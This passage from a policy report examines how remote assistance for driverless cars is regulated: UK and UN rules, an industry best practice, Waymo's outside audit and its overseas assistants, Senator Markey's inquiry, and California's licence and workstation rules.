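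The Act leaves most of the practical detail to later regulations. The government planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services from spring 2026. The regulations could still specify what an operator's staff must see and how quickly they must respond, which would make Britain's rules more specific than California's.

The first global rules for driverless vehicles will not fill the gap. A United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved them in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One of them, draft UN Regulation 185, sets out how countries would approve vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS). GlobalAutoRegs notes that late amendments changed the draft's requirements for fallback and data recording.

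The regulation was not yet in force in early December. Countries in the underlying agreement have six months from July 30 to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation takes effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States is not a party to the agreement, so the regulation would not bind American regulators.

More importantly for overseers, the first versions of the rules do not address remote assistance. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* shows that the working group that prepared the rules listed it, along with connectivity, among the subjects left out. The Transportation Research Board's *Understanding the Human Factors of Teleoperation* reports that a human factors group under the same UN commission had already identified the training of remote staff and the design, performance and position of their displays as issues.

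### The industry best practice and Waymo's audit

In the United States, the most specific guidance on remote assistance comes from the companies. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry program linked to SAE International, published its best practice in 2023. Interiano says Aurora "led the charge" to define remote assistance in that document, because the company wanted to distinguish it clearly from remote control.

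The best practice has assistants advise while the automated driving system (ADS) drives, which is the usual arrangement. According to Interiano, it also gives guidance on training assistants and responding to the event that triggers a request.

TÜV SÜD, the outside auditor that Waymo hired, examined Waymo's remote assistance program against this best practice in 2025. Such an audit can establish that a company has defined the assistant's role, trains its staff and has a procedure for requests. This information is especially useful because Waymo keeps its manuals secret.

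The audit cannot show that the interface is good. The best practice only gives examples of what to display, so an auditor has no standard for how clearly an assistant must see a bus's lights or how often assistants may be wrong. In January 2026, within months of the audit, the assistant in Novi gave the wrong answer about the school bus. This does not contradict the auditor's conclusion, since a company can follow a sound procedure and still give its staff a poor picture or a confusing question.

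Other guidance deals more directly with screens. ISO 11064, an international standard for control centers of all kinds, has a part on displays and controls. BSI, which published the vocabulary described earlier, also has a guide to human factors in the remote operation of vehicles, BSI Flex 1887. Both are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. The conference session listed by the Transportation Research Board included a talk on preliminary ISO work on remote support for automated driving, so specialists have recognized the need for a more specific standard for some time.

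### Overseas assistants and American licenses

Senator Edward J. Markey's inquiry covered remote assistance in general, but the assistants' location soon became disputed. On February 4, 2026, the day after Markey wrote to the seven companies, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that some of the company's assistants were overseas. Markey's office later found that Waymo was the only one of the seven with overseas assistants, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driver's license.

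Markey (2026) asked NHTSA on March 31 to investigate remote assistance across the industry. He accepts that assistants "are not inherently unsafe" and may be a valuable backup, but objects that companies set their own standards for location, qualifications and latency and do not reveal how often assistants intervene. His office also promised a bill that would set standards for location, qualifications and latency. The bill's reporting requirements might cover how often assistants intervene.

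Waymo replied that its staff in the Philippines hold local driver's licenses and learn American road rules, and that a team in the United States handles crashes and other complex situations. It also argues that assistants advise the car and do not drive it.

A US license is a rough measure of what an assistant needs. The driving test does not cover interpreting a street on a screen, and a person licensed in Michigan may not know every rule in Texas. Aurora says it requires a license so it can check an applicant's driving record, which is a better reason. It also wants five years of driving history and a drug and alcohol test. An employer could make similar checks abroad if foreign records were reliable.

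The case against overseas staff is strongest for remote driving. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales advised the British government to prohibit remote driving from abroad because the police would struggle to enforce the law against a driver in another country. With remote assistance, American authorities can still hold the company responsible. A ban on overseas assistants would not have prevented the error in Austin, because the assistant who gave the wrong answer was in Michigan.

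California requires remote assistants for driverless cars to hold "a valid driver's license." The rules don't name a country, and companies must record which jurisdiction issued the license, so one from the Philippines appears to be enough.

### Rules for the display, the person and the car

Few of these requirements concern the display. Germany's Act comes closest, because it requires perceptible signals and enough data to judge a proposed maneuver. California requires photographs of the workstation and, inside the car, a visual indicator of when the ADS is engaged. NHTSA's proposed brake telltale for driverless cars would add a display requirement, but for passengers rather than remote staff.

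The rules on licenses, permits, technical degrees, training and fatigue concern only the person, and those on refusing dangerous maneuvers, reaching a minimal risk condition and saving sensor data only the car. California's 30-second limit is formally a rule about staff, but a company could hardly meet it without a display that quickly makes the car's situation clear.

California's photographs could become useful for inspection because the DMV can compare different companies' workstations. But a photograph taken in good conditions does not show how the video looks when the car is in fog, or whether the screen warns the assistant when the video freezes.
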